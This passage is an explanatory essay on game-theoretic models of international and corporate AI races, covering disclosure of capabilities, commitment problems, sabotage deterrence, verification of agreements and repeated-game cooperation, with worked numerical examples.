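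According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know about one another, but the table shows that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when there are two teams and enmity is low. Roussel and colleagues conjecture, based partly on the 2013 paper, that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier to sustain, but their model doesn't include such uncertainty.

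### When the stronger side can lose

In the 2013 model, the team with the better performance always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with one that leaves room for luck. If one of two states leads by *d* in performance, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 2, 73% when it is 10, and over 99% when it is 50. The 2013 model is the extreme case, where *m* is infinite.

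Luck makes a close race much less dangerous. Under this rule, two states that know they are equal both choose a safety level of 2 / (*me*), capped at 1 (complete safety). With an enmity (*e*) of 0.2, they take every precaution if *m* is 10 or less. They choose a safety level of 0.5 at *m* = 20 and only 0.1 at *m* = 100. In the 2013 model, two equal teams would take no precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making capabilities public leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners on safety if they learn they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (*m*). In their main illustration, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

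As luck plays a larger part in who wins, states that know they are nearly tied quickly become more careful, because a small cut in safety no longer improves their chances much. A state that knows only that it is weak responds more slowly. It still expects its rival to be well ahead, so it keeps taking risks, and luck now gives it a better chance of winning with an unsafe system.

The two papers therefore disagree mainly about how predictable technological races are. Neither measures this for AI, and decisiveness may change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. It greatly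 increased its spending and later tested the bomb, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same pattern, disclosing capabilities could reduce the danger early in the race and increase it near the end.

Their other historical examples are less convincing. They argue that the Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close race and made the United States hurry, while South Africa's secret nuclear programme provoked no such response. They also blame secrecy for the American missile build-up, since the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. But in 1961, when the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, it had only 40 itself. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. So most of the build-up came after the United States knew it was ahead, when the model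 would predict less competition. The number of missiles is also a poor measure of how many precautions either side took.

### Danger from the losing side

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that only the winner could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races where the loser's precautions matter, for example because it runs dangerous tests before the winner finishes. They let the winner's precautions make up a share γ of overall safety and the loser's make up the rest. If neither side knows any capabilities, and neither was already choosing complete safety, each multiplies its safety level by

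γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*).

If both sides' precautions count equally (γ = 0.5), each side chooses 45% less safety when enmity is 0.9, but only 10% less when it is 0.2. This happens because some of a side's precautions protect a world in which its rival has won, and the more a side minds losing, the less it cares about protecting that world.

In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager called this a moral hazard and compared it to countries doing too little to cut carbon emissions because others share the benefit. Weak competitors become somewhat more careful, since their precautions matter even if they lose, but the moral hazard has a larger effect, so the overall risk rises. They therefore suggested that policymakers focus more on the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. They also warned against relying too heavily on any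 single model, including their own.

Earlier, the danger from a second system gave developers a reason to stay out of the race. In this model nobody can stay out, and the same danger makes developers less careful.

### When a laggard catches up

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a race between two states that can wait and learn. Each state can see how much the other knows. Knowledge grows by chance through three levels, and at the third, deploying the technology is completely safe. Until then, a state can deploy the strongest version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In one example, each attempt to deploy the strongest version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1% for a version one level below.

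A laggard that catches up can therefore match its earlier performance with a 1% risk instead of 11%. Whether this makes the race safer depends on what the laggard was doing before:

- If enmity is high and its crude technology has a reasonable chance of winning, the laggard was already gambling, so catching up reduces the danger.
- If enmity is moderate or its technology is too weak, the laggard was waiting. Once the two states are level, both start deploying, and the danger rises.
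- If enmity is low enough, neither state deploys anything until it is completely safe, so the gap makes no difference.

The most dangerous trailing team is one that still has a chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. Runners who are level have less need to cheat, and those far behind give up. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, by contrast, the second team never wins and affects the danger only by making the leader hurry, so a wider gap is always safer.

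*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some experimental support for the idea that laggards take more risks. However, its findings about race position came from exploratory analysis, and the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it.

Openness can also change the gap between rivals, because a state that learns how its rival's technology works can copy it. Stafford and colleagues warn that this could turn a harmless laggard into a dangerous one. Even sharing safety techniques can backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states wait while one is behind if the strongest version of the technology carries a 21% risk, but they deploy that version at every stage if a safety advance cuts the risk to 16%. Stafford and colleagues advise being wary of deliberately widening or narrowing a gap, and considering reducing enmity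 instead. *The IAEA Solution* describes another approach, a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return.

### Showing strength and showing restraint

A company that publishes its test scores shows its rivals how strong its AI is, but not whether it has stopped training a stronger one. The game-theoretic models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues can't represent this difference, because each side chooses once and can't respond to the other's restraint.

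In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that each decide when to stop for good, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. Until the rival notices and stops too, the company that stopped first falls behind and the danger continues.

In one example, with time measured in years, racing creates about a 63% chance of disaster within a year. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both stop at once. If seeing this takes more than 15 years on average, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium. The 15-year limit is generous, but it assumes an extremely dangerous race and companies that are certain of each other's rationality.

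Doubt about the rival makes the effect of better monitoring less straightforward. Suppose each company in the same example thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop:

- With an average delay of three years, both stopping on an agreed date can be an equilibrium.
- With a delay of one year, it can't. Each company would rather keep going until it sees that the other has really stopped, so neither does.
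- With a delay of six months, stopping first is worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine an agreement that a larger improvement would support.

Information about capabilities can also help companies keep an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal progress, a problem that embedded outside evaluators could reduce. When companies can respond to each other, a sudden jump in a rival's capability is evidence that it has broken the agreement. This is consistent with the 2013 result, where each company chooses only once and so can use the information only to decide how hard to compete.

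An inspector could in principle confirm that a company was keeping to a limit without publishing how good its models were, but the two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice. Records that prove a data centre is idle also reveal how large it is, which is one reason a state might see inspection as a security risk. Some agreements need both kinds of information. Amodei's proposed limits, for example, would require proof that the American companies had slowed down and an estimate of their lead.

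## Why can fully informed rivals fail to make a deal?

Rivals that hide nothing from each other can still fail to make a deal if one of them will soon be strong enough to break it. An inspector can check what a country's data centres are doing today, but not how that country will behave once it has a decisive lead.

The political scientist James Fearon developed this argument to explain wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked why rational states fight costly wars instead of agreeing on the likely result in advance. Suppose that A and B dispute something worth 1, A would win a war with probability 0.7, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, so any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than fighting.

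Fearon found two main reasons why states might fail to agree on such a division. Each may have private information about its strength or determination, along with a reason to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal but can't reach it because one of them will later have reason to break it and can't bind itself now. Of the two, only the commitment problem can prevent a deal when all the facts are common knowledge. Fearon gave little weight to the mutual doubt that can prevent cooperation in an assurance game, because he thought it farfetched that two states would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem.

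### A bargain that expires

Now suppose A is in decline. It would win a fight with probability 0.7 in this period but only 0.3 from the next period onwards. If the two sides fight, each loses a tenth of whatever remains at stake. This period accounts for 0.2 of the total value. Both sides know all of this.

If A fights now, it expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If A waits, B can offer it everything in the present period, worth 0.2, and a share of the remaining 0.8. But by then B could get 0.6 of the remainder by fighting, so it won't settle for less, leaving A at most 0.4 of it. The best peaceful deal is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 to A, which is less than the 0.6 it expects from fighting now, so A fights.

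A permanent 70–30 split would have been better for both, giving A 0.7 instead of 0.6 and B 0.3 instead of 0.2. B would sign it today, but in the next period B could get 0.6 of the remainder by fighting instead of 0.3 by keeping its word, and A can foresee this. In Fearon's own model, waiting would be worth even less to A, 0.36 rather than 0.52, because the rising side makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and B would later leave A only the 0.2 that A could get by fighting.

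Fearon observed that a declining state may start a war even if it doesn't fear an attack, because it wants to avoid the peace it would have to accept after its rival has grown stronger. His example was Germany in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia couldn't credibly promise to stay restrained in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thought this made Germany more willing to risk a world war, though he didn't think it caused the war by itself.

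The political scientist Robert Powell turned the argument into a general condition. He had shown in 2004 that the same mechanism explained models of coups, civil wars and preventive wars, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, extended it to other conflicts. Let *M* be what a side can secure by fighting now, *M*′ what it can secure by fighting in the next period, *V* the total value at stake, and *δ* the weight of the future compared with the present. Peaceful bargaining breaks down when

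*δM*′(rising) − *M*(rising) > *V* − *M*(rising) − *M*(declining).

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the surplus the two rivals save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28 and the surplus is 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.20, so no peaceful deal can last. If the shift is smaller than the surplus, a deal is possible but not guaranteed.

A large advantage from striking first can also prevent a deal. Fearon compared it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose a side wins 65% of the time when it attacks first and 35% when it attacks second. The difference of 0.30 is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, 0.20, so under any deal at least one side would rather attack. Fearon doubted that real leaders had faced such an extreme case, even in 1914. He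 thought first-strike advantages mostly narrowed the range of deals that could settle other disputes peacefully.

Powell showed that when rivals fight over a prize they can't divide, such as control of AI, the obstacle to a deal is also a commitment problem, since they could instead hold a lottery with the same odds as the fight. In our earlier race with a 5% chance of disaster, each side expects −0.45 if both race. If they tossed a coin instead, and the winner built the AI slowly enough to cut the risk to 1%, each would expect −0.09 before the toss. But after the toss, the loser would have to stand aside when racing would be its better choice.

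Better information can even make a conflict start sooner. Powell pointed out that British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made a series of concessions. War came as they grew more confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede.

### Would AI shift power that far?

A decisive lead in AI would be an extreme case of the shift in Powell's condition. If A's chance of winning fell to zero instead of 0.3, the best peaceful deal would be worth only 0.28, and A would rather fight now even if its chance of winning were 0.4. The leading state might sincerely intend to treat its rivals well, but nobody could force it to, and its government might change. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument this way and finds a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment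 problem.

Fearon himself doubts that the shift would be so large. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a country with AGI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. To disarm one, it would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation it could never test. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough, because the other side could smuggle bombs into its cities. Fearon's example is North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy.

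If he is right, coming second in AI would be damaging but survivable, and a declining nuclear power would have little reason to attack. However, his argument concerns military conquest, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that are themselves a threat to security. The argument also depends on leaders sharing his opinion. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI will do, whether or not they are correct. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of its lead, but notes that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate it when they are looking for investors.

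### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose preventing the shift through the threat of attack, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that bids for dominance through AI endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, by corrupting its training runs or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centres. If every state expects this response, none will make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make them more open to scrutiny.

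If A could always wreck B's project, its chance of winning would never fall to 0.3, and it would not need to act early. But this holds only if the ability lasts. If B is about to hide or harden its data centres, A has only a short time to strike, and easy sabotage then makes striking more tempting. If each side lost 2% of the stakes by fighting instead of 10%, A would get 0.68 by attacking now and at most 0.46 by waiting. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the ease of sabotage as a reason to expect deterrence, but it could equally be a reason to attack.

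Critics have also questioned whether the threat is believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that it isn't, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the proposal into premises, including that China would sabotage an American project to avoid losing its power, and that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. It also separates the claim that MAIM describes the present situation from the claim that it would be a good way to reach superintelligence safely, since the first could be true even if the second is false.

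Mueller raises practical difficulties. An attack subtle enough to hide who launched it may not do much damage, while one large enough to cripple a country's AI industry would invite retaliation. American AI projects belong to several companies with many sites, so making them all vulnerable enough to reassure China would be hard, both physically and politically. China also might not want to attack, preferring to let the Americans go first, steal the results and put them to better use.

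*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible default. It outlines how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres and chip supply chains. The threat alone might persuade countries to restrain themselves, but they could also end up carrying out increasingly severe attacks.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. The paper then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from a breakthrough, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Only the last extension, which adds existential and systemic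 risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals, offers much hope. The two countries may then have reason to cooperate on preventing the technology's spread, a more modest agreement than a joint pause.

### The price of being inspected

An agreement to pause or slow down would keep either side from gaining a decisive lead, so neither would have to trust a future winner. But each would need to be sure the other was complying, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the inspections needed to prove compliance can themselves be the obstacle to a deal.

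In one model, one state might arm and another wants to check that it doesn't. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but they must not reveal so much about the inspected state that the inspecting state would do better to use the information against it. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection meets both requirements.

The race with a 5% chance of disaster shows how the two requirements can conflict. A side that secretly breaks a joint pause gains 0.50 if its rival doesn't notice. If the rival notices in time to race on equal terms, both get −0.45. Inspectors therefore have to catch at least 53% of cheating to deter it. But they may also learn things that would help their own side in a race. If this raises their side's chance of winning from 50% to more than about 74%, that side will do better to abandon the pause and race. So if catching 53% of cheating means revealing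 that much, the two sides can't agree on inspections. At a 12% risk, even certain victory is worth less than a pause, so neither side would want to cheat or exploit what it had learned. Each side would then need inspections only to reach the necessary 81% confidence in the other.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that when inspections reveal nothing of military value, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat and however slowly the other side can respond. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheats is no better off than it would have been without a deal, and both sides save the cost of arming for as long as they comply. A state can usually prove that it isn't arming by letting inspectors in. If it refuses because it can't trust the inspectors' government with what they would see, its rivals' ignorance results from a commitment problem.

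Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. The outside world was therefore never sure that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count. The Cold War superpowers faced the same trade-off between verifying limits and exposing weaknesses. These three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

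AI may be an especially hard case. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how arms control depends on a technology's civilian and military uses. In the 2025 collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" where civilian and military uses look alike and are found throughout the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors of AI might need to see algorithms and training data that reveal both military and commercial secrets.

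Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinct from civilian AI, for example by requiring it to carry digital watermarks or run on separate hardware. This would make limits on weapons easier to verify, but it would do little about a civilian project close to a dangerous breakthrough. An agreement to limit the most powerful systems, whoever builds them, would need to track large concentrations of computing power instead.

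*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks for such an agreement. Satellites and infrared images could help find undeclared data centres, and suppliers' records could show who bought specialised components. Inspectors could check building designs for hidden rooms, and cameras could guard against tampering with chips. A company that claimed to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations would arouse suspicion. But inspectors would struggle to find data centres that were well hidden, such as those underwater. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection with Vaynman and Volpe, adds that outside signals alone are unlikely to show whether a data centre is doing permitted work. Checks that are safe for the inspected side may therefore reveal too little.

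Other proposals try to limit what inspections reveal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. It also suggests that AI systems might one day review secret material and report only whether a developer had complied, although both sides would first have to trust the AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest computing clusters. It notes that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets. Inspecting fewer sites would expose fewer secrets, but it would work only while dangerous AI still required the largest clusters.

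### What could make a deal hold?

Inspections can't help A in the bargaining example because A already knows everything. A deal would require a change in the size or speed of the shift, the losses from fighting, or the means of enforcement. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | A fights now | A's best peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| A's later chance of winning is 0.45, not 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
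| A's chance falls to 0.5, then to 0.3 a period later | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Fighting costs each side 0.2, not 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| An outsider enforces a permanent 70–30 split | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A promise to share the prize, as in Tan's model, changes none of these numbers, because B would have to keep it after becoming stronger. B could instead hand over a source of power now, which A would keep whatever B later decided. European states that gained territory used to let their rivals make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets this custom in the same way. In AI, B might hand over computing chips or copies of the leading models. If these raised A's later chance of winning to 0.45, a deal would be possible.

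Such transfers are also dangerous, because they equip a second developer that might cause a disaster and because concessions can encourage further demands. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

A can also reduce the shift without relying on B's promises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. This would leave the country less exposed if it fell behind, but it wouldn't make anyone's AI less likely to escape control.

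Slowing the shift helps because A gets something in each period before it becomes weak, and it has less reason to fight in any period when each drop is smaller. In the table, splitting the decline into two steps is just enough to avoid a fight. In Fearon's version, where B makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, the same decline would have to take four periods. Limiting the speed of AI development for safety could therefore also make a political settlement easier.

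Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the 2025 collection that a faster, more open race might be more stable, because the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do. She could be right if war would result from a misunderstanding, but a faster race makes war more likely if the cause would be a shift in power that both sides understand.

Mutual vulnerability makes fighting more damaging, both for A now and for B later. In the example, a deal becomes possible once a fight would do each side damage worth about 14% of what is at stake. Nuclear weapons surely put the damage from a major war far above that, which is why Fearon's doubts about AGI matter so much. Nuclear weapons do less to deter covert sabotage, because a threat to answer a corrupted training run with a nuclear strike is hard to believe. Deterrence also costs money to maintain, which Powell identified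 as a separate cause of war. In our example, two equal sides would each get 0.4 by fighting, but peace would be worth only 0.35 to each if guarding against the other forever used up 0.15.

An outside enforcer would solve the problem, since B could then make a promise it couldn't break. Governments already play this role for companies in their own countries, which they can fine or shut down. The United States and China have no such authority over them. Brundage proposes that a coalition of states make access to advanced chips and cloud computing depend on meeting agreed safety standards. Those that break the standards would face tariffs, the remote shutdown of hardware and, in extreme cases, military threats. Withholding chips would work only against a country that couldn't make enough of its own.

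## Can repeated dealings sustain restraint if there may be a last move?

Rivals with no outside enforcer can still keep an agreement if each can punish the other for breaking it. This stops working if one of them can make a move that the other can never respond to.

AI developers choose between racing and pausing with each new generation of models. Suppose two sides repeatedly play the game with a 5% chance of disaster. The payoffs are the same each time, and a disaster is a serious setback that both survive. Each side pauses until the other races, then races in every round after that. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

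A side that breaks the pause gains 0.50 in that round but gets −0.45 instead of 0 in every later round. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, it can expect nine more, so it can expect to lose 4.05 from the punishment. Breaking the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below about 53%. For a side that cares less about the future, that chance must be higher to deter it. This could be true of a company that is running out of money or a leader about to leave office.

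Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing in every round is still an equilibrium. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) found that even experienced players in laboratory games with no fixed end often failed to cooperate when cooperation was an equilibrium.

### How a last round undoes restraint

Suppose both sides know there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither has any later punishment to fear, so both race. In the ninth, each knows the other will race in the tenth whatever happens, so it gains nothing by holding back, and both race again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to the eighth round and every earlier one, so each side ends up with −4.50 instead of 0. Hume's farmer used a two-step version of this reasoning.

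Competition over AI may have a last round even though nobody knows when it will come. A side that gains a decisive lead no longer has to fear retaliation, so the round in which it gains that lead is the last one that matters. Tan's model covers only this final stage. In a longer contest, a side can also bring on the last round by racing.

Suppose again that there is a 90% chance of another round, and that an actor racing alone might gain a decisive lead. If the lead only protected that actor from punishment, the chance of gaining it would have to be above 88% for breaking the pause to be worthwhile. If the lead also brought a payoff of 1 in every later round, a chance above 27% would be enough. That chance probably rises as AI becomes more powerful, so a pause that held for several generations of models could fail when it mattered most.

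Restraint can unravel even if no round is certain to be the last. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which the chance of another round falls steadily towards one half but always stays above it. Each player gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a player who cooperates while the other defects loses 3. If defecting against a cooperator earns 5, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, however slowly the chance of another round falls. If it earns 4, cooperation can last, provided the chance falls slowly enough.

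In the AI example, punishment stops deterring once the chance of another round falls below 53%. If both sides knew that the chance would fall towards 50%, they would foresee that point and could reason backwards from it. If it never fell below 55%, they could keep pausing. How quickly developers expect the contest to be settled may therefore matter more than whether it has a definite end.

### When restraint survives a last round

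Backward induction works at a 5% risk because the last round has only one equilibrium, so nothing that happens earlier can change how it ends. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1985) proved that, under weak conditions, a game with a fixed end can have many more outcomes. In the 1998 version of the theorem, it is enough that, for each player, a single round has two equilibria with different payoffs for that player. If the game is long enough, almost any average result can then be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it.

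At a 20% risk, the AI example meets this condition, because each side gets 0 from a joint pause and −1.80 from a joint race. Both sides can pause in every round, including the last, since neither gains by racing alone.

A dangerous last round can also sustain restraint in the safer rounds before it. Suppose the first nine generations of AI each carry a 5% risk and the tenth carries a 20% risk. Each side plans to pause in the tenth only if the other has paused in the first nine. A side that raced early would gain 0.50 but later lose at least 1.80, so both can pause throughout.

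This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, if one side raced early, both would be better off forgiving it and pausing in the tenth round, so a side that expects to be forgiven has little to fear from the threat. Benoît and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, noted that equilibria of this kind may be vulnerable to such renegotiation. Second, the last round may offer the largest prize. If winning it is worth 3 instead of 1, the last round is a prisoner's dilemma even at a 20% risk, and the whole agreement unravels.

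Uncertainty about the end can also help sustain restraint. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Shared knowledge of the danger may help two rivals pause, but pausing is harder if they also both know exactly when the contest will end.

A little doubt about the rival's character can have the same effect. In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that players may cooperate for much of a game with a fixed end if each thinks the other might be a conditional cooperator, meaning a player who cooperates until their opponent defects.

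Suppose there are ten rounds with a 5% risk, and A is choosing between racing from the start and pausing until B races. If B is a conditional cooperator, A gets 0 by pausing and −3.55 by racing. If B races from the start, A loses 0.95 by pausing in the first round. A should therefore pause if it thinks there is at least a 21% chance that B is a conditional cooperator. With 100 rounds, a 2% chance is enough. A selfish B also has reason to act like a conditional cooperator, because this keeps A pausing. But B will stop pretending as the end approaches, because there is less future cooperation to protect.

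Small doubts had the opposite effect in the earlier case, where a slight chance of facing a committed racer was enough to start an arms race. The effect depends on which kind of unusual rival each side thinks it might face and how many rounds are left in which both could benefit from trust.

### When cooperation breaks down in experiments

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986), 35 students played 25 games of ten rounds each. Each student kept the same anonymous partner throughout a game and then changed partners. Each round paid both students 60 pfennigs if they both cooperated and 10 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 145 and the cooperator lost 50.

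The students first learned to cooperate and then learned to stop before their partners did. In the last five games, 96% of pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds, and once either student defected, both defected until the end. In the 13th game, students intended on average to defect in round 9.2. By the 25th, the average had fallen to round 7.4, although it was 5.5 in one group and 9.0 in another. Selten and Stoecker couldn't tell whether cooperation would eventually disappear. They argued that the 1982 theory didn't fit their results, because it predicts the same pattern in beginners, whereas their students had to learn it.

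Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one in which students played 20 or 30 games. Each game had four or eight rounds and a strong or weak temptation to defect. For each version, the table shows what students did from the 16th game onwards and how confident a player needs to be that the partner is a conditional cooperator, using a calculation like the one for A and B.

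| Game | Confidence needed | Cooperated in first round | Average round of first defection | Cooperated in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds, strong temptation | 100% | 20% | 1.3 | 3% |
| 8 rounds, strong temptation | 41% | 57% | 3.1 | 4% |
| 4 rounds, weak temptation | 41% | 45% | 1.7 | 4% |
| 8 rounds, weak temptation | 19% | 88% | 5.3 | 3% |

The two games that required 41% confidence had statistically similar first-round cooperation, although one was twice as long. Embrey and colleagues concluded that people cooperate more in longer games because they have more to gain from cooperating, not because they find it harder to reason backward from a distant last round. By the same calculation, eight rounds of the AI example would require 26% confidence.

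In all four versions, students increasingly followed a rule of cooperating until a chosen round and then defecting, or defecting sooner if their partner did. In the most cooperative version, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier with every ten games. Simulations based on the students' choices suggest that first-round cooperation could stay above 80% for hundreds more games in that version, but would soon drop below 10% in the other three.

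A much longer experiment found that the process can stop. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) analysed the play of 94 people recruited online, who each played an average of 375 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Players defected earlier and earlier for about a week, but then the pattern stabilised. About 40% of them almost never defected first, even though this earned them less than the others. The rest settled on defecting at around round 8, and overall cooperation stayed above 84%.

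In simulations by Mao and colleagues, cooperation unravelled to the first round if fewer than about 10% of players were resilient conditional cooperators. With 40%, cooperation stayed stable for at least 4,000 games. This supports the idea that a minority of conditional cooperators can make restraint worthwhile for selfish players, though the players may have guessed that they would meet the same people again.

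These results are less reassuring for AI than they look. Cooperating until round eight of ten is a good result if every round counts equally, but it could be disastrous if the last two rounds decide who controls the technology. Developers will also go through the contest only once, so they will have no earlier games from which to learn either to defect sooner or to cooperate. The resilient cooperators stayed in the experiment despite earning less, but a company that kept losing ground to its rivals might not stay at the frontier.

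### Pacing when there is no last move

Restraint is easier to sustain if each side can always respond to the other's moves. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that can change speed at any time, and calculates how dangerous AI has to be before they can pace themselves instead of racing.

Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' maximum speed, *α* the rate at which racing raises a company's own profits, *β* the rate at which it reduces its rival's, and *λ* the rate of disaster once AI is past the safety limit, the most that safety research can handle. If *λ* is constant, there are three cases:

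- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are equilibria.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

These results apply to strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. The first boundary is the extra profit growth each company gets if both race instead of pacing. If the rate of disaster is below this, both are better off racing. The second boundary is the growth a company gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the rate of disaster is above this, a leader gains by slowing down at least briefly, even against a rival that never does.

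Suppose racing raises a company's profits by 20% a year and reduces its rival's by 10%, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI. The boundaries are then disaster rates of 5% and 10% a year. At 7%, the companies might pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other.

Pacing in this model doesn't depend on punishment. A company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader stays at the safety limit, or pauses if it has already passed that limit. Once they are level, both advance at the speed of safety research. But an agreement to pace could come too late. If AI has gone too far past the limit, both companies race even under this strategy, because waiting for safety research would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

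Punishment can also support pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that when racing is a credible threat, companies can use a grim trigger to sustain permanent pacing if, at every stage, each would earn at least as much by pacing forever as by racing forever.

Faster safety research makes racing less attractive because a company that races gains less speed over one that paces. If the danger is constant beyond the safety limit, fast enough safety research eliminates the racing equilibrium. But if the danger grows in proportion to how far AI is past the limit, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, because AI moves past the limit more slowly.

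In the example, if companies discount future profits at 30% a year, racing stops being an equilibrium once each year's worth of AI progress past the limit adds more than about 7.5 percentage points to the annual rate of disaster. That threshold would fall to 4 points if safety research could move almost as fast as AI. If each year's worth of progress adds less than 4 points, the companies can remain stuck in a race however fast safety research becomes.

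### Hidden progress

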